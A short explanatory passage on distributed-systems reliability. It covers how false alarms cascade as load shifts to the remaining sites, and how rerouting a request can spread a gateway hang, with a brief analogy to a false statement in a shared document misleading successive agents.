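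False alarms are more dangerous in a busy system because one can lead to another. If four sites run at 70% of capacity and a false alarm removes one, the load on the other three rises to 93%. They then answer more slowly, which may look like another failure. If the software removes a second site, the load on the last two rises to 140%. An operator can stop this chain by limiting how much capacity the software may remove without a person's approval.

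Rerouting work doesn't help if the cause of the failure goes with it. *Failure Atlas* describes a gateway that could hang for two minutes when a request contained a dead image link. While hung, it stopped answering health checks, so the software managing the servers restarted it. If the client then sent the same request to another copy of the gateway, that copy would hang too. A false statement in a shared document can likewise mislead both the original agent and its replacement.
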